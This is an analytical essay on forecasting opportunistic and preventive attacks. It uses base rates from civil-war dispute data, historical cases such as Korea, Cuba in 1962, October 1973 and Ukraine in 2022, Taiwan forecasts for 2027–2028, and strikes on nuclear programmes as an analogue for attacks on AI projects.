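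A list of opportunistic attacks also omits attacks on states that were not distracted. Suppose rivals attacked distracted states in 2% of years. That would be strong evidence for opportunism if they attacked other states in 0.5% of years, and evidence against it if the rate for other states was 3%.

The forecaster therefore needs four numbers:

| | Attacked | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted | a | b |
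| Not distracted | c | d |

The rate ratio compares the two rows:

rate ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

A ratio of 1 means attacks were equally common with and without distraction. A ratio of 2 means they were twice as common during distraction, so about half of the attacks on distracted states would have happened anyway. The forecaster can therefore estimate how many attacks were opportunistic without knowing the motive for each one.

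Gleditsch and colleagues published all four numbers for civil wars between 1946 and 2001. Each row of their data covers one possible attacker and one possible target in one year, and an "attack" is the start of any militarised dispute, including a threat.

| | Dispute begun against the target | No dispute | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in civil war | 391 | 18,197 | 2.1% |
| Target not in civil war | 958 | 90,337 | 1.0% |

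States in civil wars faced disputes at 2.0 times the ordinary rate. At the ordinary rate, they would have faced about 195 disputes instead of 391.

### Civil wars

It would be natural to attribute the extra disputes to opportunism. Gleditsch and colleagues showed that this is probably wrong.

After allowing for borders, relative power, alliances, trade and democracy, a civil war in the target still added 0.2 percentage points to a typical yearly chance of a dispute of 0.35%, an increase of a little over half. When each pair of states was compared only with itself in other years, the odds of a dispute were about 1.6 times as high while the target was in civil war. So the link is real, though somewhat weaker than the simple ratio of 2.

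Using mostly newspaper archives, the researchers then classified more than 400 cases from 1946 to 1997 in which a pair of states began a dispute while at least one was in a civil war. Many of the disputes were about the civil war itself. Outsiders sent troops to help rebels, governments chased rebels across borders, and stray fire hit neighbours. Only 15% were potentially opportunistic, a residual category for any outside attack over an unrelated issue, whether or not the attacker had been waiting for an opportunity.

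In this part of the analysis, Gleditsch and colleagues used the Correlates of War list of civil wars. Disputes began in 4.3% of years for pairs of states with a civil war and 2.1% for pairs without one, a surplus of roughly 150 disputes. Among the disputes that both states had been in from the start, 156 were about the civil war. When the researchers removed those, the rate for pairs with a civil war fell to just over 2%, about the same as for pairs without one.

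This doesn't prove that nobody exploits a rival's civil war. As they point out, opportunistic attacks could still occur if civil wars also prevented a similar number of other disputes. That is plausible, because a state can arm the rebels instead of attacking, as Liberia did in Sierra Leone. The subtraction also combined attacks *on* states in civil wars with attacks *by* them, so a rise in one could hide a fall in the other.

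Still, it is the best available test, and it suggests that when a target is in a civil war, a forecaster should raise the chance of an unrelated attack little, if at all. It is hard to say how far this applies to foreign wars, because a foreign war takes an army away from home, which a civil war often doesn't, and leaves neighbours with fewer rebels to support.

### A protector at war

Kim and James studied a question closer to Taiwan. They used data from 1946 to 2000 to test whether other states started more militarised disputes in years when the United States was at war. They concluded that states dissatisfied with the American-led order did. They measured dissatisfaction by comparing each state's alliances with America's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical).

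The raw counts in an appendix to *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* support the paper's conclusion less strongly than its wording suggests. In these counts, a state "started a dispute" in a given year if it started at least one, against anyone.

| | United States at war | United States not at war | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied states | 208 of 1,207 (17.2%) | 580 of 3,559 (16.3%) | 1.06 |
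| Satisfied states | 96 of 756 (12.7%) | 309 of 1,819 (17.0%) | 0.75 |
| All states | 304 of 1,963 (15.5%) | 889 of 5,378 (16.5%) | 0.94 |

The rates and ratios are calculated from the published counts. Overall, states started slightly fewer disputes when the United States was at war. Dissatisfied states started slightly more, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Satisfied states started far fewer, perhaps because some were helping the United States fight.

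Kim and James did find a statistically significant difference between dissatisfied and satisfied states during American wars. But that difference could exist even if dissatisfied states behaved much as they always did. A forecaster who wants to know what China will do if America goes to war needs to compare how a dissatisfied state behaves when America is at war with how the same state behaves when America is at peace.

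Their regressions give somewhat more support to the idea. In the first model, a state whose alliances score −0.345 (one standard deviation below zero) starts about 17% more disputes when the United States is at war, and a state at the extreme of −1 starts about 70% more. Kim and James report that the increase is clear only below about −0.3. There may well be an effect for the most hostile states, but it is modest for most of them.

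Kim and James also counted 139 disputes with the United States itself, of which 33, or 24%, began while it was at war. The United States was at war in 27% of the observations, so distraction doesn't seem to have encouraged these disputes either. Kim and James put more weight on the full wars, four of five of which fell in American war years. But they code a year as an American war year if the United States fought any war in it, so a state that went to war with the United States could itself have created the "distraction" it appeared to exploit. Five wars are also too few to support a conclusion.

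Another estimate, by Kim and James, uses functional power parity. They calculated that a weaker state starts 22% more disputes when America's remaining advantage over it falls from zero to −0.054. The lowest value in their data is about −0.04, so the estimate is for a situation that never occurred, and its uncertainty range is very wide.

There are two broader problems. America's war status is the same for every state in a given year, so the 1,963 wartime observations reflect only a handful of wars, including Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. The count also includes disputes with any state, so even an exchange of threats in 1968 between two African states that America had no intention of defending would count. Someone forecasting an attack on Taiwan would want only deadly attacks on states that America was expected to protect.

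### Turmoil, disasters and wars that spread

There is little evidence that political upheaval invites attack without a civil war, although Iraq and Somalia both attacked countries that had recently had revolutions. Gleditsch and colleagues found that, after accounting for civil war, a country going through a change of regime was no more likely to face a dispute. Kim and James did not find more disputes in a new American president's first year, though a change of president is a much milder disturbance. Neither study looked specifically at coups or assassinations.

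Natural disasters could also distract a state. *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* hypothesizes that sudden disasters shorten the time between disputes for rival states, because leaders who handle a disaster badly look for a foreign quarrel to divert attention. That would make the stricken state more aggressive, so even if the link were confirmed, a forecaster would need to know which state attacked to tell whether rivals exploit disasters.

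For foreign wars, the closest thing to a base rate is Liebel's observation that 26 of 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or 27%, spread beyond the original belligerents. This is not the chance that someone will attack a country at war, because it includes states that joined to help that country, such as China in Korea. It also misses attacks that historians list as separate wars, such as the Balkan League's attack on the Ottomans while they were fighting Italy. Finally, it gives the chance that at least one outsider joins, which is far higher than the chance for any particular rival.

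Wars that spread also lasted longer, averaging 552 days compared with 358 for wars that didn't. Some of the difference is probably because new participants prolonged the fighting, and some because a long war gives outsiders more time to join. Unlike a rate per war, a rate per year of war would account for how long each war lasted.

### An illustration for distracted protectors

A Taiwan forecast requires a count of lethal attacks on states whose protector was at war, and none of these studies provides one. Until someone does, the best a forecaster can do is see how such a count would work. The numbers below are invented, for a hypothetical set of 50 pairs of rivals, each with a protected target, observed for 60 years.

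| | Attack | No attack | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector at war | 6 | 594 | 1.0% |
| Protector at peace | 12 | 2,388 | 0.5% |

The rate ratio is 2, the same as for civil wars, but with far less behind it. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a rate ratio starts from the standard error of its logarithm:

√[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)]

Here the standard error of the log ratio is about 0.50, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.75 to 5.3. The data would be consistent with distraction making attacks somewhat rarer or five times more common. The formula also assumes that the observations are independent, which they aren't if one American war distracts the protector of 20 countries at once.

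Disputed cases make the problem worse. Suppose two of the six attacks resemble China's in 1962, and the forecaster decides that the protector wasn't really at war in either. Those two move to the lower row, and the rates become 4 in 598 and 14 in 2,402. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.15, so reclassifying two attacks removes most of the effect.

The forecaster can also go wrong by applying the ratio to the overall rate of attack, when it applies only to the peacetime rate. There are 18 attacks in the table's 3,000 observations, an overall rate of 0.6% a year. Doubling that rate because the protector is at war gives 1.2%, which is too high because the 0.6% already includes the wartime attacks. The correct answer is 1.0%, double the peacetime rate of 0.5%.

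## When distraction did not bring attack, and when attack surprised forecasters

Forecasters have misjudged the risk of attack in both directions. American leaders feared a Soviet strike in Europe while the United States was occupied with Korea, and again during the Cuban missile crisis, but neither strike came. Some analysts worried that China would attack Taiwan during the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but by early December 2026 it had not. But Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, and Russia in 2022, when experienced analysts thought they probably wouldn't.

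### Europe during the Korean War

In early 1950, American officials saw the Soviet Union as aggressive but exhausted. Frank Pace, who became Secretary of the Army that year, later recalled that a war with Russia so soon was the last thing anyone could imagine. North Korea invaded the South in June, and within months American leaders feared a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

According to Costlow (2025), in *Opportunistic Aggression in the Past and Lessons for Today*, American officials assumed that Moscow was behind the invasion of South Korea. They thought a government that would attack in Korea might also attack in Europe while American troops were in Asia. President Truman was also thinking of the 1930s, and believed that letting North Korea succeed would lead to a third world war, just as similar incidents had led to the second.

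Truman based his plans on this forecast. He prioritized reinforcing Europe over winning in Korea and sent most newly trained forces to Europe. His administration also refused General MacArthur's requests to attack targets in China. Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, warned that losses from such attacks would leave the United States unable for two years to respond to a war in Europe.

The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe. The reinforcements don't explain this well, because Europe was vulnerable throughout the Korean War. General Ridgway, who succeeded MacArthur, thought that NATO's forces in 1952–53 were still "wholly inadequate" against a sudden full-scale attack. American atomic bombs may have deterred Stalin anyway, although the arsenal was small and the bombers were also needed in Korea.

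Stalin's own letters suggest another explanation. In August 1950 he wrote to Klement Gottwald, the president of Czechoslovakia, that the Korean War had drawn America's attention away from Europe. He considered this an advantage because it gave the communist governments there time to grow stronger. So Stalin noticed the distraction and wanted to use it for something other than an attack. (He was also defending an awkward decision, his boycott of the UN Security Council, so the letter may be partly an excuse.)

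The war widened in Korea rather than in Europe. At the end of September 1950, with his army collapsing, Kim Il Sung asked the Soviet Union to intervene directly. Documents in *Cold War Crises* show that the consultations that followed between Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang ended in China's decision to enter the war. A forecaster who looked only for a second front in Europe would have missed China's entry, the most important escalation of the year.

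### Berlin during the Cuban missile crisis

When American leaders discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, they immediately thought of Berlin. West Berlin lay inside East Germany, and the Soviet Union had been pressing the Western powers to leave it since 1958. Costlow quotes Kennedy's prediction that Khrushchev would "just grab Berlin" if the United States attacked the missile sites.

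Kennedy and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, both drew an analogy to 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. Rusk suspected that Moscow wanted to provoke an American attack on Cuba, which would confuse world opinion and help the Soviets justify moving on Berlin.

They also had other evidence. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that Moscow would "be compelled" to end the Western presence in Berlin if the two sides could not agree. An intelligence source at the United Nations also reported that the Soviets intended to take the city. But by 24 October the CIA had detected no unusual movements by Soviet or allied forces in response to the American blockade of Cuba. Evidence about troop movements should have counted for more than threats, which are easy to make, but Costlow finds that the CIA's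 report did not change the leaders' overall view.

The Soviets had a real opportunity to attack. Kennedy thought they could take West Berlin within a couple of hours, and the Joint Staff calculated that invading Cuba would, for eight days, leave too little airlift for Europe or the Far East.

General Curtis LeMay, then Air Force chief of staff, credited his bombers' nuclear alert with keeping the crisis from expanding into war. He had an interest in that conclusion, although it may be partly true. Kennedy had also publicly promised to defend West Berlin by "whatever action is needed".

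The Soviet evidence points more to Moscow not wanting a second crisis. According to *Warsaw Pact*, a study of the alliance's part in the crisis, Moscow didn't explain its motives to the East European governments until long afterward. A government planning a fight over Berlin would probably have prepared its allies for one. In *Breaking with Moscow*, Time's excerpt from a Soviet insider's memoir, a Foreign Ministry official recalls that there was no contingency plan in case the Cuban operation failed. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky later remembered that when a deputy foreign minister suggested answering the blockade with pressure on West Berlin, Khrushchev replied sharply that he could do without such advice.

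Kennedy's forecast was also conditional. He predicted that the Soviets would move on Berlin if the United States attacked Cuba, and he chose a naval blockade partly to avoid that. Since he never ordered the attack, we can learn little from the peaceful result about whether he was right. The result is better evidence against the broader claim that a Caribbean crisis alone would tempt Moscow to take Berlin.

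### How leaders choose their analogies

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied this kind of reasoning in *Analogies at War* (1992), a book about the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. He argued that leaders use analogies to work out what kind of situation they face, what is at stake, and which responses are likely to succeed, which are morally acceptable and which are dangerous. They tend to choose analogies by superficial similarity and to keep them even when someone points out important differences.

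Khong found that the Korean War was the most influential analogy in 1965. Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries divided between a communist north and a non-communist south. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency. President Johnson and most of his advisers still reasoned from Korea. Khong thinks the analogy affected their choices and wasn't just used to justify them to the public. For example, it helps explain why Johnson escalated gradually, since China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border.

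For a forecaster, an analogy is a reference class with a single case. That case either ended in an attack or didn't, so it gives a base rate of 100% or 0%.

Kennedy's comparison with Hungary has the problem that Khong describes. In both 1956 and 1962, a Western attack on a small country might have given Moscow cover for using force in Europe. But Hungary was in the Soviet bloc and had no Western protector, while West Berlin had American, British and French garrisons and American nuclear protection. Kennedy could also have considered the Korean War, which distracted the United States for three years without bringing a Soviet attack in Europe. A forecaster who lists several cases before choosing one is less likely to be misled by one striking similarity.

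After Russia invaded Ukraine, comparisons between Taiwan and Ukraine became common. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, warned in 2022 that Ukraine today might be East Asia tomorrow. Ukraine and Taiwan are both democracies that a larger, authoritarian neighbour claims in whole or in part. However, China would have to cross a sea to invade Taiwan, whereas Russia could invade Ukraine by land.

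### Taiwan and the year 2027

The best-known forecast about Taiwan did not originally depend on distraction. On 9 March 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told a Senate committee that he thought the threat to Taiwan would materialize within six years. Xataka's *En 2021, un almirante lanzó una predicción sobre China que hizo temblar* describes how this became the "Davidson window", which closes in 2027. Two years later William Burns, then CIA director, said that Xi Jinping had ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027.

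These are different claims. Davidson described a growing threat without giving a probability, while Burns described an order about readiness, and an army can be ready for a war that its leaders never start. Even so, "2027" came to sound like the date of an invasion. EurAsian Times' *China Will Not Invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports that in 2025 US defence officials flagged 2027 as a possible time for an attack.

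The US intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. Their main finding was that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027*, 2026). The agencies also found no fixed timeline for unification. They believed that Chinese officials saw an amphibious invasion as very difficult, with "a high risk of failure" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). TaiwanPlus' *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027* lists the main influences on timing as Chinese readiness, Taiwanese politics and the prospect of American intervention.

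By October, US officials had gone further and considered an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, relied on two current officials, one former official and another person familiar with American thinking. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations and left the Central Military Commission with two members instead of the usual seven. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. One official described an invasion as probably the most difficult military operation since the Normandy landings.

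Other officials disagreed about how reassuring this was. Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026) reports that the American diplomat Michael DeSombre said investors were exaggerating the chance of a conflict by 2027, and that he credited deterrence. In late November, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, warned that China might take major action if it disliked the result of the 2028 election. Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Previews Reagan Forum as Taiwan Warns on China* (2026) quotes him as saying that the threat "might get delayed" but remained. Both officials had reason to take the positions they did, since DeSombre wanted to claim that American policy was working and Chen wanted to keep Taiwan's supporters alert.

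Chinese naval activity had meanwhile increased. A Taiwanese security official counted 53 Chinese naval, coast guard and other government vessels between Japan and the South China Sea on 28 October and more than 100 on 3 November, according to Il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d'assalto e lo spettro dell'invasione*. By 12 November his count had fallen to 55. Chen thought Chinese ships might be rehearsing a maritime quarantine, according to The New Indian Express' *Taiwan warns Canada's Carney that deeper ties with China come with risks*. A quarantine would be a serious escalation, but a forecast question about invasion alone would resolve "no".

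The year of greatest concern has moved from 2027 to 2028 for good reasons, particularly the purges. But if forecasters can move the date whenever it gets close, nobody could ever show that the warning was wrong. Stating a probability for each year would avoid this problem.

### The Iran war as a test of distraction

The 2026 war with Iran is a better test of whether China exploits American distraction than the war in Ukraine, because in Ukraine the United States sent weapons but did not fight. *Does the Iran war increase the risk of a Chinese attack*, a March 2026 analysis in the Hindustan Times, reports that the United States had moved military assets from the Indo-Pacific to the Middle East and that it and its allies had used up many of the weapons they would need to defend Taiwan. The effects on maintenance and readiness could last for years.

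Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's top Asia official under President Biden, did not think the war greatly raised the near-term chance of an attack. But he thought a "less ready, distracted and spread-thin" American military would bring the date forward, and that medium-term risk was "going up substantially". Analysts worried most about the period from 2028 to 2032, when Xi's expected fourth term ends.

China also had strong reasons to wait. It probably could not yet invade quickly enough or with few enough losses. Even overstretched American forces could inflict huge losses, and they had recent combat experience that included using AI. Beijing also hoped that President Trump would weaken America's commitment to Taiwan as part of a wider deal.

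China had not attacked by early December 2026. This fits Ratner's view as well as it fits the view that distraction makes no difference, because he had not expected an attack so soon. To test his forecast, we would need the probability of an attack in 2028–32 both with and without the Iran war, but we will observe only one of those histories.

Analysts could use the length of the war to explain almost any outcome. A short war would let American forces return to Asia, but it might also encourage China to attack before the United States had replaced its missiles. A long war would use up more American weapons, but it would also give China time to finish its military reforms. All of these effects are plausible, so a forecaster who uses them has to decide beforehand which will be largest.

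The war may also have reduced the near-term risk of a Chinese attack. One American official told Reuters that China appeared to have learned from Iran and Ukraine that it must move fast and avoid a long conflict. If so, China will want better-prepared forces before it attacks. A war that weakens the protector can therefore also make a potential attacker more cautious.

### October 1973

On 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence still considered war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

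The mistaken forecast rested on what Israelis later called "the Concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers or missiles that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This was a reasonable lesson from 1967, when Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force on the ground and won in six days. Israel also had good intelligence that Egyptian leaders had thought this way. But in late 1972 President Sadat adopted a more limited plan. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, to restart diplomacy over the territory Egypt had lost in 1967. This plan did not require Egypt to win the air war or defeat Israel.

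False alarms made the forecast harder to correct. Sadat had declared 1971 the "year of decision", but no war followed. In the spring of 1973 Egypt again appeared to be preparing an attack. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the army took expensive precautions. When no attack came, Zeira seemed to have been right. In October he interpreted similar preparations as an exercise.

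Some American analysts had done better for a while. In late May the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that war by autumn would become a "better than even bet" if diplomacy remained stuck. But by early October, American agencies no longer expected a major attack.

American distraction is a weak explanation for the timing of Egypt's 1973 attack. American combat troops had already left Vietnam, and the United States was able to begin a large airlift of weapons to Israel on 14 October. The analysts' main mistake was misjudging Sadat's aims. They asked whether Egypt could win, but Sadat thought he could gain something from a war without winning it.

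### February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine surprised some governments much more than others. On 19 January 2022, President Biden said he guessed that Vladimir Putin would "move in", and on 18 February he said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, told his parliament in February that the probability of a large-scale escalation was low. The invasion began on 24 February.

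French intelligence also failed to forecast the invasion of Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous" cost and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but Putin evidently expected a quick victory. To forecast the invasion, French analysts needed to estimate Putin's beliefs about the war, which were much less realistic than their own.

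The sceptics also had precedents. In 2014 Russia took Crimea with little fighting and then used limited, partly deniable force in eastern Ukraine. In the spring of 2021 it massed troops near the border and then announced a withdrawal. Anyone who treated the next build-up as a repeat was relying on a reference class of one case, as Israel had done in October 1973. American officials had detailed intelligence on Russian plans, so the inside view was better in this case.

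Most of these official forecasts are hard to score because they gave no numerical probabilities. Reznikov's "low" could have meant 2% or 20%. The invasion was strong evidence against his judgment if he meant 2%, but only mild evidence if he meant 20%.

Russia also did not wait for the United States to be busy elsewhere before invading Ukraine in February 2022. America had left Afghanistan the previous August and had fewer troops at war than at almost any time since 2001. In December 2021, Biden had publicly ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. Putin's opportunity came from the lack of a commitment to defend Ukraine, and counting cases in which protectors were distracted would not capture that.

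### Competing explanations

A forecaster might try to sort these cases into the four-cell table used for counting attacks. The codings below are illustrative, with the United States as the protector.

| Target | Was the protector at war? | Did the attack happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 1950–53 | Yes, in Korea | No |
| West Berlin, October 1962 | No, but in a crisis over Cuba | No |
| Taiwan, 2022–25 | No, but arming Ukraine | No |
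| Taiwan, 2026 | Yes, with Iran | No |
| Israel, 1973 | No | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2022 | No, and it had made no promise to fight | Yes |

The table consists of cases famous for surprising people. It omits attacks that everyone expected and quiet years that nobody worried about, which makes it look as if distraction prevents attacks. A different selection that included Japan's attacks in 1941 and Azerbaijan's in 2023 would suggest the opposite.

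Motive seems to matter more than opportunity in most of these cases. Sadat and Putin wanted to change the status quo enough to attack without an American war to help them, while Khrushchev had an opening in Berlin and chose not to use it. But people usually infer a motive from an attack that has already happened, and a declared motive is not enough to predict one. Sadat threatened war and Russia issued sweeping demands before they attacked. Gromyko also threatened Berlin, and China calls Taiwan its most important issue, but neither the Soviet Union nor China followed with an attack.

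Perhaps defenders see the danger and compensate for it. Davidson now says he hopes he was wrong about 2027, and that if China doesn't invade, the countermeasures may have worked. Of the many countermeasures, Xataka mentions American missile units in the Philippines, Japan's decision to double its defence spending as a share of GDP, and longer military service in Taiwan. But under this argument either outcome would support Davidson's warning or his advice, so neither could count against him. More useful evidence comes from times when the defence got weaker or stayed weak. NATO remained badly outnumbered throughout the Korean War, and the United States moved forces away from Asia in 2026. Neither period brought the feared attack, so compensation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

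Attackers may also wait. Cheng, Rapp-Hooper and colleagues suggest in their introduction to the podcast *Is Time on China's Side?* (2026) that countries whose position is improving often wait, while those that fear decline may feel pressure to act. Waiting would fit China in 2026 if its leaders expect their forces to improve or Taiwan's politics to shift in their favor.

Waiting moves the risk to later years without necessarily reducing it. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of an attack at 2% a year from 2027 to 2031, or 9.6% over the five years. After learning that China would probably wait for the 2028 election, the forecaster might lower 2027 to 0.5% and raise each later year to 2.4%. The five-year total would still be about 9.7%. Someone who lowered only the 2027 figure would be claiming that the delay made China less likely to attack at all, which needs a separate argument.

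### What a peaceful year should do to an estimate

The sample may also be too small to favour any of these explanations. The Korean War and the Iran war together provide roughly four years. If a protector's war elsewhere raised the annual risk of attack to 50%, four peaceful years in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. Ruling out even quite large effects would require data from more American wars.

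Small risks are much harder to distinguish. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual risk of an attack during distraction is either 1% or 4% and considers the two equally likely. The average estimate is then 2.5%. After a peaceful year, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the higher figure is correct:

0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.99) = 49.2%

The table shows how different evidence would change the forecast.

| Evidence | Chance that the risk is 4% | Average annual risk |
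|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 2.5% |
| One peaceful year | 49.2% | 2.48% |
| Five peaceful years | 46.2% | 2.4% |
| One year with an attack | 80% | 3.4% |

It would take about 45 peaceful years to offset the effect of a single attack on the estimate, because an attack is four times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, while a peaceful year is almost equally likely under both. This assumes that the risk is constant and the years are independent. Neither is quite true of Taiwan, where the same leader makes the decision every year.

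Peaceful years are much better evidence against high estimates than against low ones. Suppose the annual risk is either 1% or 30%, and both are again equally likely at first. Five peaceful years would reduce the chance of the higher figure from 50% to 15%. A forecaster who put the annual risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan at 30% after Russia's invasion of Ukraine should therefore have lowered that estimate substantially by now, while one who put it at 2% has little reason to change.

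## Preventive attacks and power shifts as reference classes

A state may launch a preventive attack whether or not its rival is distracted. In the AI version, a government decides that a rival is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and attacks the rival's AI projects before they succeed. No state has publicly done this. Possible historical analogues are attacks on nuclear programmes, wars between rising and ruling powers, and preemptive wars. Their rates range from under 5% to 75%, largely because the rates are percentages of different things.

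### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, because the attacker also aims to delay a technology that would change the balance of power. In 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941, along with the known cases in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back. They used the results in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) to judge how likely an attack on Iran was.

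They counted 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Most happened during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, the Iranian and Iraqi strikes on each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. They found only two in peacetime, Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Even the count of two involves a judgment. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes an American missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 and an American and British attack on an Iraqi machine-tool plant in 1998. Neither is among the two peacetime strikes, presumably because both belonged to the long conflict that followed the Gulf War.

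The count needs updating because Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 and struck Iran again in the war of 2026. The BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) compares the June 2025 strikes with the two earlier Israeli raids. If each country's campaign in each year counts as one attack, the total rises to 20 in 85 years, or 0.24 a year. The rate up to 2007 was the same, so the recent strikes look less exceptional than they felt. A forecaster could also treat the 2026 campaigns as a continuation of those in 2025, which gives a total of 18.

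The definition of an attack matters much more than the update. *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Horschig, 2024) identified 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942 by including assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks. The yearly averages below are calculated from these counts.

| What counts as an attack | Number | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime strikes on facilities (Fuhrmann and Kreps) | 2 | 1941–2011 | 0.03 |
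| All strikes on facilities (Fuhrmann and Kreps) | 16 | 1942–2007 | 0.24 |
| Strikes, assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks (Horschig) | 70 | 1942–2023 | 0.85 |

Assassination was the most common method in Horschig's count, ahead of airstrikes. Seven of the 70 attacks came after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period. States try to hide these attacks, so 70 is probably too low, and some of the recent increase may appear only because older attacks stayed secret.

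The base rate could also be calculated per nuclear programme. Georgia Tech describes data showing that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. Roughly 30 states have at least explored building nuclear weapons, so about 30% of programmes have had scientists targeted in these ways. That rate is high, but it includes cases from the end of the Second World War, when the Allies and Soviets raced to seize German scientists.

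### How often a state that considers a strike carries it out

To estimate the chance that one frightened state will attack one rival, the denominator should be pairs of states in which one had a reason to attack. Yearly averages for the whole world don't give that chance. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, offer a way to find such pairs. For each state that might build a bomb, they list the countries that it saw as independent and direct threats to its security, which they regard as the most likely to consider a preventive attack. Nobody seems to have used their list to calculate a rate of attack.

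Fuhrmann's case histories allow a rougher calculation. They include 14 pairs of states in which one struck the other's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, outside a war between the two. The grouping below is illustrative and counts the June 2025 attacks as strikes.

| Position of the possible attacker | Considered a strike and held back | Struck |
|---|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons, and the target did not | US–China, US–North Korea, Soviet Union–South Africa | Israel–Iraq, Israel–Syria, Israel–Iran, US–Iran |
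| Neither had an arsenal | India–Pakistan, South Korea–North Korea | None |
| Was behind the target | Egypt–Israel, Libya–Israel, Pakistan–India | None |
| Both had nuclear weapons | US–Soviet Union, Soviet Union–China | None |

Four of the 14 pairs, or 29%, ended in a strike. When Fuhrmann wrote, Israel and the United States had only talked about bombing Iran, so the same pairs would have given 2 of 14, or 14%. Both countries later bombed Iran in the same month, which doubled the rate. The rate would be 21% if the forecaster decided that the United States had joined an Israeli war already in progress. All of these figures are probably too high, because a government that considers a strike and drops the idea can often keep that secret, and because Fuhrmann's list stops in about 2012.

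The last two rows matter most for AI. Every strike in the table came from a state that already had the weapon and wanted to stop a weaker rival from getting it. If China attacked American AI projects, it would be attacking a rival that was ahead of it and had nuclear weapons. There were no strikes in the five pairs where the possible attacker was behind or both sides had nuclear weapons. But five pairs is a small sample, and even if the true strike rate were 29%, there would be no strikes in five pairs nearly one time in five.

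Fuhrmann found that an attack is more likely when the two states have a history of violent conflict and when the target is authoritarian. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, for example, partly because the two had never fought a major war. China and the United States do have a history of violent conflict, since they fought each other in Korea, but only an American attack on Chinese AI would have an authoritarian target.

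The evidence on whether the prospect of retaliation deters preventive attacks is mixed. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. But Fuhrmann also reports that the United States did not bomb China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that India did not attack Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. Both findings can be true if these concerns stopped some attacks but did not predict attacks in general. The statistical result comes from targets without nuclear weapons, so it is poor evidence that China would accept the risk of American retaliation.

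In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps also forecast that an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States and its facilities were too dispersed for an attack to work well. The attack came 13 years later. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so they had begun to build the history of conflict that was missing in 2012. The forecast had no probability or deadline, so we can't call it wrong, but the dispersal of Iran's facilities evidently did not prevent an attack.

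AI projects resemble nuclear programmes in some respects. The most advanced systems need large data centres, which are hard to hide and take a long time to replace. A civilian purpose might not protect them. Iraq's Osirak reactor was officially civilian when it was bombed, and so was Iran's Bushehr power plant, which Iraq bombed repeatedly. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, although it wasn't trying to prevent anyone from gaining a lead in AI.

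The differences mostly make a strike less attractive. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, whereas American AI companies have many data centres and can copy a trained model to another site. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that peacetime strikes delayed nuclear programmes only modestly, and that the successful ones came long before the target was close to building a bomb. An attacker following that pattern with AI would have to strike while the evidence of danger was still weak.

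### Power transitions

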